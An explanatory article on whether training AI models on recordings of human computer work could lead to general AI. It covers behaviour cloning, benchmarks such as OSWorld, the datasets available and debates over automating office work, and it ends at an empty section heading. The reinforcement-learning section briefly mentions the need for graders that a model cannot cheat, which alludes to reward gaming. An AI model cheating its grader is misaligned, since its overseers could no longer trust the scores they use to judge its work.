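# Could training on recordings of human computer work lead to general AI?

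## What is a recording of computer work, and how does a model learn from it?

A recording of computer work is a video of the screen while somebody uses the computer, with or without a log of their keyboard and mouse input. Some AI researchers and companies propose to collect very large numbers of these recordings and train models on them, much as developers trained language models (the systems behind chatbots) on text. They want to build computer-use agents, AIs that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and some see this as a route to general AI. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which presents a model named FDM-1 from the small San Francisco company Standard Intelligence, says a general computer agent needs video on the scale of the internet, just as the language model GPT-3 needed text on that scale. Critics doubt that enough recordings exist, or that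 copying what people did on a screen teaches a model the thinking behind it. Others think newer training methods have made the recordings unnecessary.

### One minute in a spreadsheet

Imagine a bookkeeper with a sheet of expenses, the amounts in cells B2 to B40. A minute of work might go like this.

| Time | What the screen shows | What the bookkeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The top of the sheet | Scrolls to the bottom |
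| 0:05 | Rows 12 to 41; cell B41, beside the word "Total", is empty | Clicks B41 |
| 0:08 | B41 selected | Types =SUM(B2:B40) and presses Enter |
| 0:16 | B41 reads 48,210 | Nothing for 22 seconds, then clicks B17, which reads 9,400 |
| 0:40 | B17 selected | Types 940 and presses Enter |
| 0:45 | B41 reads 39,750 | Presses Ctrl+S to save |

A recording of computer work, called a trajectory, is a sequence of observations (what the screen showed) and actions (what the person typed, clicked or moved). An action label records which action took place at a given moment.

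The recording doesn't include the bookkeeper's goal. During the 22-second pause, the bookkeeper presumably noticed that the total was too high and looked for the error, but the recording shows only an unchanging screen. The bookkeeper may have had a receipt for 940 on the desk, or may have guessed at the correction. The trajectory also doesn't show whether 39,750 is the right total.

Real recorders capture more than the table shows. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of tools, data and models for computer-use agents, includes a recorder that runs in the background on a person's own computer. It stores screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text fields on the screen that screen readers for blind users also rely on. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) also captures the computer's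 sound and the underlying code of web pages.

The raw log is also much more detailed than six rows, since a typical task can produce thousands of low-level events. Wang and colleagues merge these by rule. Consecutive key presses become one typed string, a run of scrolling becomes one scroll, and they keep only the start and end of each mouse movement. After merging, their trajectories average 18.6 steps. They then pair each action with a frame. For a click, they use one from before the mouse began to move, because a frame taken at the instant of the click would already show the pointer on the button, and a model could "predict" the click from the pointer's position. Clicks make up much of the merged log. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which reused logs from the same project, counted 771,945 actions in 154 hours of clips, and 53% of them were single clicks.

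Standard Intelligence does far less merging. Its model FDM-1 works on video at 30 frames per second, so the bookkeeper's minute becomes 1,800 frames, most of them with no action. FDM-1 treats each key press, key release and scroll event as a separate token, the basic unit that a model predicts. It splits each frame's mouse movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and sorts each part into one of 49 size classes. The company says it keeps this much detail because continuous activities such as scrolling or 3D modelling do not break up well into screenshots and single clicks.

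### Raw video, logged video and demonstrations

Raw screen video contains only the middle column of the table. In describing a model that learned to play Minecraft from online videos, OpenAI points out that such footage shows what happened but not the exact key presses and mouse movements that caused it. Some of these are easy to guess. For example, a formula that appears in a spreadsheet cell was probably typed there. Others are harder to guess, such as the keys pressed to save a file, which may change almost nothing on the screen. An inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames around it, can fill in many of the missing actions, but p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* warns that its model can miss, or invent, actions that leave no visible trace.

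Video with logged actions also has the right-hand column. p(doom)'s *IDM Eval Set* is a small example. It pairs five-second clips of ordinary desktop work with the input logs that the operating system captured, but it still doesn't include the goal of the work.

A demonstration is a trajectory in which a person carries out a stated task, usually to train a model, so it includes the instruction (such as "total the expenses and correct any obvious typing errors"). Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 demonstrations. They checked every task by hand, graded each one for clarity, variety and complexity, and threw out those with fewer than five steps. They accepted demonstrations with mistakes because they thought a model also has to learn to notice and repair them.

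Recordings that contain more information tend to be scarcer. Standard Intelligence reports 11 million hours of screen video, 275 times the 40,000 hours that contractors recorded with action labels.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from a trajectory is behaviour cloning: train a model to predict the action that the person took, given what the person had seen and done so far. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, describe it in two steps. The model learns how probable each human action is in a given situation, and then it acts by drawing from those probabilities. In symbols, training looks for

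$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the person took, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $p_\theta(a_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded action before receiving it as input. The probability of the whole series of actions is the product of these terms, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

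Researchers give the model different information for predicting the next action. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the paper on OpenAI's Minecraft model, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) use past and present frames but not past actions. Wang and colleagues have demonstrations, so they add the written instruction. Kanervisto and colleagues use only the current screen, partly because a longer history contains more false clues. Even a single frame can contain one. In the shooting game *Doom*, firing the plasma gun produces a long blue flash, and a model can learn to fire when it sees the flash, although the flash is the effect of firing.

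A language model learns by the same formula, with words in place of actions. It maximises the summed log-probability of each next token given the tokens before it. OpenAI notes that in text the "action labels" are simply the next words. Text therefore comes with its labels, unlike most video. A smaller difference is that a language model learns to predict every token, which then becomes context for later ones, whereas in behaviour cloning the model learns to predict only the actions and uses the pictures between them as context.

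At 0:16, the total of 48,210 has just appeared. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a half-trained model chooses among three actions.

| Possible next action | Model's probability | Loss if the person did this (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| Press Ctrl+S | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Scroll up | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Click B17 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The bookkeeper clicked B17, so the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is 3.00. Training then adjusts the weights to make that click more probable in this situation. If its probability rises to 0.15, the loss falls to 1.90, and the probabilities of the other two actions fall by a total of 0.10 because all three must add up to one. After many similar examples, the model may learn the general habit of checking for an amount ten times larger than its neighbours. It may also learn something useless, such as a tendency to click in row 17.

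Training treats the recorded action as the right answer, even if it was a mistake. If the bookkeeper had saved the wrong total, the same formula would have made the model more likely to save that total. Once the model acts on its own, its choices can also lead to screens unlike any in the recordings, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

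Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. For a language model, that data is web pages, books and code, and the model is not given tasks or graded on them. Standard Intelligence pretrains directly on computer actions, without starting from a language model. Wang and colleagues take a model already pretrained on text and images and fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case demonstrations. Both methods are behaviour cloning, but fine-tuning uses tens of thousands of trajectories to teach an already knowledgeable model how to operate a desktop, while pretraining on millions of hours of recordings is meant to supply much of the knowledge as well.

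In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training adjusts it according to a score, the reward. The software, the task and the scoring rule together form the environment, and one attempt from start to finish is a rollout. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that supply them, often speak of the task and its grader separately. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region and a program compares the result with a reference solution. For the bookkeeper's sheet, a grader could open the saved file and check that B41 holds 39,750. If the model makes 64 attempts and four pass, training makes the choices in those four more probable. If all 64 fail, the model has nothing to learn from, which is why several of the interviewees want tasks that a model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the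 time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. The method needs no recording of a person, but it does need somebody who knows that 39,750 is correct and can write a check that the model cannot cheat.

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced, and a synthetic trajectory is a record of a model doing a task instead of a person. These trajectories usually come from rollouts that passed their grader. Barber and Denain report that laboratories train models to imitate such successes, which is again behaviour cloning, but with a model's actions as the answers. One good trajectory is enough for this, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task with different outcomes. Synthetic datasets were already sizeable by 2025. Wang and colleagues compare their own collection of human trajectories with other datasets, including AgentTrek, a web dataset that has no human trajectories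 but holds 10,398 tasks, almost half as many as theirs.

### What OSWorld measures

Many of the results on computer-use agents come from one test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with real programs for spreadsheets, documents, email, images and the web. The agent receives an instruction and a view of the screen, and it responds with mouse and keyboard commands. When it stops, a script written for that task checks the state of the machine and scores the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12.24%.

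Scores have since passed the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official standings for the corrected version of the test, listed the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026 and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Passing the human figure means less than it may seem to, because the people in the original study were college students, probably new to some of the software, and the tasks are short. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues in which most tasks need fewer than ten steps, a few minutes' work for a person. Epoch AI also reviewed each task and found that about 15% need only typed commands, that a short program can replace much of the clicking in a further 30%, and that around 10% contain serious errors. OSWorld therefore measures whether an agent can finish short, realistic chores by any method,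 and only partly whether it can use a screen and mouse as people do.

Scoring the end state also hides where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The length of a task, or its horizon, makes a larger difference. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate test of 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, fully completed 44.33% of the tasks.

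### What counts as general AI

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. To judge the case for recordings, we can define it as an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work done on computers as well as a competent professional, and that can learn unfamiliar work.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rival definitions by whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. OpenAI's definition requires systems that can already "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the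 kinds of cognitive test psychologists give people. The workable definition above is looser than some of these because it leaves out physical work, and stricter than OpenAI's because it requires the ability to learn.

The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the exact tally should be treated with some caution. For a model trained on recordings, the requirement to learn is the hard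 one to meet, because the model could match the bookkeeper on every kind of sheet in its training data and still be unable to use an accounting program that nobody had recorded.

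## Why might recordings lead to general AI?

The small AI research group p(doom) makes one of the fullest cases for this in *crowd-code*, which describes a tool that records programmers at work. Several of the group's members also belong to the Technical University of Munich (Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The group points out that AI models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but struggle with ordinary work that people would pay for. It calls this "a data problem" rather than "a capability problem", because models do what developers train them to do, and developers have hardly any data on how people work through a long job.

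p(doom) therefore wants to record people at work and train models on the results, which it calls "prolonged behaviour cloning". It expects this to teach models to stay on one problem for hours or days, to explore as people do, and to learn as they go. The argument rests on four premises, most of which other advocates share:

1. Most cognitive work passes through a screen.
2. Text on the internet mostly records finished work, while recordings capture how people got there.
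3. Predicting text at scale produced broad abilities, so predicting actions at scale should too.
4. Enough recordings exist, or people can make them.

The group also thinks research on new model designs should wait until developers have exhausted the data, because AI is still "severely data-bottlenecked". The group accepts that current designs have weaknesses. For example, their memory use grows with the length of the input, and it is hard to work out which of many early steps led to a success much later.

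The need for so much data could instead mean that the model is bad at learning, which a better design might fix. A new bookkeeper becomes useful within months, without watching colleagues for a million hours. In a comment on an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks models learn much less than people do from each example. He expects developers to get around this anyway, partly by using far more data than any person sees, which is worthwhile because they can train a model once and then run many copies of it. If he is right, p(doom)'s order of priorities could work even though the models learn inefficiently.

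### Does most cognitive work pass through a screen?

Adept, a startup founded in 2022, built its plans on this premise. Its chief scientist, Ashish Vaswani, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Vaswani told Fortune (2022) that Adept wanted machines to act for people, not just talk with them. In a blog post, the company defined general intelligence as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* quotes the post alongside an interview with Adept's chief executive, David Luan.

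An AI can use software through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Luan chose the screen instead because, he says, hardly any workflows have an API for every step. People already do this work with a mouse and keyboard, so an agent that works the same way can learn from them.

A lot of office work leaves little trace on the screen. If a bookkeeper phones a supplier and then corrects an invoice, the recording contains only the correction. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes a broader kind of data, first-person video of people's lives, which might at least capture the phone call. Remote work also moves more conversation into chat windows and video calls, where screen recordings can capture it. Some demanding jobs already happen almost entirely on screen. Patel's example is a small company's tax return, which involves searching through emails and online orders,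 chasing people for missing invoices, and filling in a form.

A newer objection is that AI may not need the screen for much of this work. Coding agents edit files and run commands as text, and Epoch AI found that a short program can replace much of the clicking in a good share of OSWorld's tasks. p(doom)'s own recorder now captures the text in a programmer's editor and command window instead of video, because training on video takes a lot of computing power.

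The group also had to redesign the recorder because AI agents now do so much of the coding. The first version missed many of the agents' edits and did not label the ones it caught as an agent's work. The new version tries to separate what the user typed from what an agent or another program changed. As agents take over more of the work, a recording of a programmer contains less programming and more supervision, meaning what the person asked for, accepted, rejected and revised. p(doom) hopes to turn those judgements into rewards for reinforcement learning. That could be valuable, but a model would learn much more about what people want from software than about how they write it.

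### Do recordings capture the process?

A finished spreadsheet doesn't show the wrong total that the bookkeeper noticed and corrected. Programmers, p(doom) writes, "explore, revise, undo, test, change direction, and learn", but most published code shows little of this. The group has recorded some of its own work to capture this process. *AGI-CAST* (Srambical, 2025) presents screen videos of four p(doom) researchers over three months, with single sessions of up to 12 hours. The videos show them starting projects, reading papers, hunting for bugs and watching training runs. p(doom)'s earlier *crowd-code-dataset-1.0* recorded the edits of 25 people character by character.

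Some text on the internet also shows how people work through problems, such as revision histories, bug reports, and forum threads in which people try several fixes before one works. These often include the reasons for each attempt, which screen recordings usually lack.

Models have also learned to revise their work without millions of hours of recordings. By June 2025, Patel was describing how OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 broke problems down, reacted to their own reasoning and corrected themselves when an approach wasn't working. He summed up how such models are trained as getting them to solve maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

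The premise is most convincing for habits that people rarely write down. An experienced programmer looking for a bug in a large project jumps between files, skips most of what is in them, and goes back to something they saw an hour ago. p(doom) calls this knowing where to look. Few people could fully explain how they do this, but a recording would show which files they opened and in what order.

A recording can show that a programmer changed direction but not why. Researchers often have to infer the reasons and add them to the data. For *VideoAgentTrek*, they generated a short inner monologue for each step, giving the intent behind the action and the change it should produce. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) used a three-step procedure to label the intentions behind senior engineers' recorded actions in a code editor.

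### Does the success of text carry over to actions?

Luan made a general argument for copying people in the Latent Space interview. He recalled a debate with a Berkeley professor who thought that building general AI would require reproducing all the computation that went into evolution. Luan replied that a model can take a "giant shortcut" by copying what people already know. He thought language models had done this for the written word, and that the same method would extend to images and other data. He also thought that starting from nothing with reinforcement learning would waste effort on rediscovering what people know. But he did not think copying was enough by itself, and expected further progress from combining it with the lessons of reinforcement learning.

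Standard Intelligence's comparison with GPT-3 applies this argument to computer actions. A weakness of the comparison is that people write to communicate with a reader, which isn't why they move a mouse. Someone explaining a calculation to a stranger has to include the steps and enough background to follow them. In the bookkeeper's minute, the most informative action is one click after a 22-second pause, and the rest is mostly scrolling, typing and moving the pointer. A model that predicts every small movement may use much of its training to learn the exact path of the pointer, which hardly matters to the accounts.

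The company says text and ordinary video carry information at a fairly even rate, while a screen recording can go from a cursor crossing a blank page to a fast scroll through dense text. It designed its video encoder, which compresses the frames, to handle both. This helps the model read the screen, but it can't supply the reasons for a person's actions if those reasons never appeared there.

The best reply is that predicting actions well requires a model to infer the reasons. Let $g$ be the person's goal and $h_t$ everything in the recording before step $t$. The probability of the next action $a_t$ is then

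$$p(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_g p(a_t \mid h_t, g)\,p(g \mid h_t)$$

The model has to estimate how likely each goal is and what somebody with that goal would do next. Suppose a bookkeeper who is looking for an error would click B17 with probability 0.6, and one who is not would click it with probability 0.01. If the model assigns a 10% chance to this bookkeeper looking for an error, it gives the click a probability of 0.069. If it uses the long pause as evidence of checking and raises that estimate to 80%, the probability of the click rises to 0.482 and the loss falls from 2.67 to 0.73. Training therefore favours a model that infers the bookkeeper's goal, even though nobody labelled it.

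This only works when the recording contains some evidence of the goal. If the bookkeeper corrected the figure because of a receipt in a drawer, the model can learn how often people make such corrections but not when they are right. Authors include this kind of evidence on purpose, while recordings capture it only by accident, so an hour of recorded work probably teaches a model less about reasoning than the text a person could read in an hour. But recordings also contain emails, documents and code, along with what people did after reading them, so recordings and text overlap as training data.

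Some evidence suggests that scale helps with imitation. A model that copies people can rely on false clues, such as the flash that follows a shot in *Doom*. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* reports that in a simple test problem, more data and a deeper network together made a model rely more on the real causes of an action, at least for some types of causal reasoning. Models of up to 1.2 billion parameters followed a similar pattern in video games. But an office worker's goal is often less obvious than a player's goal in a game.

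Standard Intelligence also found that its model FDM-1 could steer a car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data. This is surprising for a model of computer use, but it is much narrower than the range of tasks that GPT-3 could attempt.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the carmaker Tesla have a design that relies less on the analogy. In their joint project, which Musk calls Macrohard or Digital Optimus, xAI's language model Grok decides what to do and a second model carries it out on the computer. Musk, quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk Unveils Digital Optimus* (2026), describes the second model as working from the last five seconds of screen video and keyboard and mouse input. He suggested that the system could in principle simulate the functions of whole companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,”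 a Playful Dig at Microsoft*.

The second model's five seconds of history are enough for clicking and typing, but not for keeping track of why a project changed direction an hour ago. A language model handles that, so the design is not evidence that predicting actions produces general intelligence by itself. Musk also described how the system operates, but not whether the companies train it on recordings of people. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their contributions. That data could be documents and code rather than screen recordings.

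### Are there enough recordings?

The proposal's supporters disagree about whether training data is still scarce. Standard Intelligence says its huge video collection has solved the shortage, and that computing power is now the limit. p(doom) says that, apart from its own recordings, there are no large open datasets of people's working screens that are suitable for training. The two are partly talking about different material. Standard Intelligence draws on online videos, such as film editing, coding livestreams and games, while Srambical has in mind the "billions of hours" of everyday work that nobody records.

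Patel was sceptical in June 2025 because no large body of computer-use data existed for pretraining. He quoted the startup Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Online videos have since proved useful on a smaller scale. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) turned them into more than 53,000 trajectories, which improved several agents' results on OSWorld.

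Recordings of everyday office work are harder to get. In April 2026, Meta began installing software to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). By late June, Meta had paused the programme after a backlash from staff, as IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported.

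### Three claims of different strength

People who favour recordings may be claiming that recordings are enough to produce general AI, that general AI can't be built without them, or that they are enough to automate most office tasks even if general AI never arrives.

The most ambitious claim is that recordings are enough for general AI, and the developers themselves do not make it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital comes closest. Its *Standard Intelligence*, which announces an investment in the company of that name, describes the plan as scaling up the data and letting "the generality emerge", which is evidence of what investors hope for. Standard Intelligence writes that many technical problems must be solved before there can be general learners that are also aligned (that reliably do what people intend). p(doom) thinks general AI will need to find things to learn from beyond its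 original training data. Both companies' caution makes sense if general AI has to learn unfamiliar work, since a recording can only show work that somebody has already done.

The claim that recordings are necessary is easier to refute, because a single success without them would disprove it. Standard Intelligence makes a version of this claim about computer-use agents. It calls for internet-scale video and says that agents built from image-and-text models with reinforcement learning can't do long tasks. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, completed more than two-fifths of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which counts against this. However, AI companies rarely disclose all their training data, so recordings may have contributed to that result. Luan's claim that recordings are a "shortcut" seems easier to defend, since they could save a lot of time even if there are other ways.

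The claim about office tasks is much weaker, because an agent could process invoices, update customer records and book travel without being able to learn an unfamiliar profession. Meta's stated aim was this narrower one. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that agents for everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them".

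### Bricken and Patel on office work

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that even if AI progress stalled completely and models never gained general intelligence, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because the tasks are valuable enough and it is "sufficiently easy to collect data" on them. Bricken didn't mention recordings here, and the data could also be written examples or practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

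Patel replied that if progress stalled, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. His main reason was that models don't improve on the job as people do. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. A model could learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. He still paid a person to do the work, and he did not think more data would help much.

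Greenblatt agreed that mass automation would need further progress, but was less convinced by the podcast example. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's problem, and that no company had yet made this easy for users. That helps Bricken's case for any task where someone can collect enough examples.

Bricken and Patel disagree partly because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs. Suppose agents could do 80% of a bookkeeper's work. A firm with ten bookkeepers might manage with two, if it could give those two all the remaining work. A firm with one bookkeeper would still need somebody for the equivalent of a day a week. Patel thinks the remaining work is hard to separate, because the employee's knowledge of the firm affects almost every task. If he is right, firms would keep most of their employees even if agents could do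 most of the steps.

Nobody can test either prediction directly, since progress did not stall, but the two sides also made forecasts about computer use that are easier to check. Bricken and an Anthropic colleague, Sholto Douglas, expected that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an agent to do their taxes and leave it to gather the receipts, ask about doubtful cases and file the return. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do this for a small business as well as a competent manager could in a week. The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that Patel was right to expect reliability to take longer, although newer models may do better. The results are weaker evidence about the 25% figure, because in Bricken's scenario companies can keep collecting data after progress in AI has stopped.

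## How much recorded computer work exists, and can more be collected?

Bricken's forecast assumes that data on office work is easy to collect, but hardly anyone has published such data so far. Advocates of training on recordings say developers are running out of text and need a new source of data, while sceptics reply that recordings are far scarcer than text ever was.

### Two arguments from scarcity

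The usual estimate of the text supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Epoch AI's article about the work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen sooner if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the models cheaper to run.

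Epoch AI's researchers have revised this forecast before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The newer estimate leaves out private text, such as company emails, much of which would appear in recordings of office work.

p(doom) uses the shortage to argue for recordings. Srambical writes that developers have "saturated the internet" and increasingly pay people to label data and build practice environments by hand. That is a good reason to look for another source of data, but it doesn't favour recordings over reinforcement learning or model-made data, which are also ways to get past the limits of public text.

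According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued the opposite, that computer use has "no pretraining corpus". He allowed for two ways around the problem. Training on text might already teach a model a lot about how software interfaces work, and reinforcement learning might need little data. But he had seen no public evidence that models needed less data than before, and in June 2025 he thought computer use was still in its "GPT-2 era".

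The comparison he borrowed from Mechanize, with training GPT-4 on the text of 1980, comes from the essay *How to fully automate software engineering*. In it, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) still see a use for human data. They expect developers to start with data from professionals doing the job, so that a model succeeds often enough to earn some reward, and then to switch to reinforcement learning in realistic environments, which Mechanize is in the business of building. Their comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that enough data already exists, and possibly a reason to record more.

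People had already written and published text for their own reasons before it was used to train AI, but most computer work goes unrecorded. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, said in a 2024 interview that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes this remark because Wang now leads the Meta laboratory that tried to record the company's staff.

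### What exists, in hours

The exception is video that people have put online. In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube for software tutorials. A small language model used the titles, descriptions and keywords of 500 million videos to select about 20 million that seemed to be about operating software. A second model then scored each of these for relevance, clear instruction and picture quality, based on its first minute. This left 4.16 million videos, totaling about 300,000 hours.

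At the other extreme, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, asked experts to think up tasks they would do in a real job and recorded them doing those tasks in 87 open-source programs, including the 3D modeller Blender and the accounting program GnuCash. The recordings include every click, drag, scroll and key press, timed to the millisecond. The resulting dataset, VideoCUA, covers about 10,000 tasks but totals only 55 hours.

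| Collection | Hours | What it shows | Action labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Intelligence, online video | 11,000,000 | Film editing, coding livestreams, games and more | A model inferred them |
| Xiong and colleagues | about 300,000 | YouTube software tutorials | A model inferred them |
| OpenAI, online Minecraft video | about 70,000 | One game | A model inferred them |
| Standard Intelligence, contractors | 40,000 | Computer use | Yes |
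| *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* | over 8,300 | Video games | Yes |
| OpenAI, Minecraft contractors | about 2,000 | One game | Yes |
| AGI-CAST (Srambical) | 646 | AI researchers at work | None |
| VideoCUA (Nayak and colleagues) | 55 | Tasks in desktop programs | Yes |
| ScaleCUA | 18.5, if 30 screenshots make a second | 2 million screenshots | Yes |
| AgentNet (Wang and colleagues) | 3.9 on the same basis | 421,000 screenshots of desktop tasks | Yes |

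Standard Intelligence says the largest open dataset contains less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames per second. The figure seems to come from ScaleCUA, an open collection of screenshots. According to Nayak and colleagues, its 2 million images would last about 18.5 hours at that speed. People often spend several seconds on a step, so a dataset with one screenshot per step covers much more working time than its length as video suggests. AgentNet's 421,000 screenshots make 3.9 hours of video, but at three seconds a step they represent about 350 hours of work.

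Even as a statement about video, the claim needs a qualification. AGI-CAST, released in 2025, is 32 times as long as the supposed maximum, but it has no action labels, and the company was writing about datasets that do. Among labelled recordings of desktop work, the claim seems to have been roughly right until VideoCUA appeared in March 2026. Open gameplay datasets are far larger, but they don't show office work.

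AGI-CAST's recordings are also unusually long. Its 147 sessions average about 4 hours 24 minutes, while the average VideoCUA task takes 20 seconds. Training data from such long sessions could include someone returning to a problem after a lunch break. But the recordings show only four people in one line of work, and one of them supplied 374 of the 646 hours.

A private company owns the largest labelled set of general computer use, which has 40,000 hours of recordings and is about 700 times the size of VideoCUA. Researchers outside such companies can study unlabelled recordings of real work or labelled recordings of short tasks, but they have almost no long, labelled recordings of people doing their jobs.

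### What 11 million hours amounts to

Standard Intelligence's collection is 11 million hours long, equivalent to 5,500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The company says it trained FDM-1 on only a portion of it.

To compare this with text, we can convert the hours into tokens. The company's video encoder fits 1 hour 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, so the collection comes to

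$$\frac{11{,}000{,}000 \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{100 \text{ minutes per million tokens}} = 6.6 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

This is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for public text, but the result depends heavily on the encoder. Standard Intelligence says ordinary image-and-text models need a million tokens for one minute of such video. At that rate, the same collection would come to 660 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimated stock of public text, without containing any more information about how people work.

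Counting actions avoids this problem. The logs behind *VideoAgentTrek* average about 5,000 actions an hour. At that rate, 11 million hours would contain 55 billion actions, or about one for every 5,000 tokens of public text. The true number is probably lower, because those logs came from people carrying out set tasks, and ordinary work includes more reading and waiting. The comparison somewhat understates the value of recordings, because a model also learns from what is on the screen. But if the useful part of a recording is what people chose to do, even the largest collection is small next to the text developers already have.

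The content of the recordings matters as well as the quantity. Xiong and colleagues searched half a billion YouTube entries and found about 300,000 hours of good software tutorials. That is less than 3% of 11 million hours, though their standards were strict and other sites hold more. The rest of an 11-million-hour collection presumably includes a great deal of gaming, livestreams and lower-quality footage. Tutorials are also biased, because the presenter normally knows the answer before recording.

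### How much work could people record?

Srambical hopes to train on the "billions of hours" of screen work that nobody captures. We can roughly check that figure by guessing that 500 million people, about one in seven of the world's workers, each spend four hours a day at a computer on 230 days a year. That makes 460 billion hours a year. With only 100 million people and two hours a day, it is still 46 billion, so "billions" is cautious even for one year's work. On the higher estimate, people do 11 million hours of screen work about every 13 minutes.

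Much of this work is repetitive. A clerk who enters 60 invoices a day produces thousands of near-copies in a year, and other clerks enter similar invoices in the same program. Epoch AI adjusted its text estimate for quality and repetition, so comparing it with raw working hours would be unfair. If 99% of the 460 billion hours added nothing new, 4.6 billion would be left, over 400 times Standard Intelligence's collection. The lower estimate would leave 460 million, about 42 times the collection. Nobody has measured the share of repetition, and it could be well above 99% for the simplest actions.

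How much the repetition matters depends on what a developer wants the model to learn. Nearly every hour of office work involves a drop-down menu, so a few thousand hours should supply plenty of examples. But some kinds of work, such as untangling the accounts of a bankrupt shipping company, might fill only one working hour in a million. A random sample of 11 million hours would then contain about 11 hours of such work, and a sample of 40,000 hours would most likely contain none. General AI needs to handle many such rare jobs, which is the best argument for collecting recordings on a huge scale despite the repetition.

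Recording only unusual work would be better, but it is hard to arrange. Xiong and colleagues could easily discard most of YouTube because the videos had titles, but recordings of office work don't come with titles. A person or program has to look through each recording to find out whether it contains anything new, and by then any private information in it has already been saved.

### Paying people and asking for volunteers

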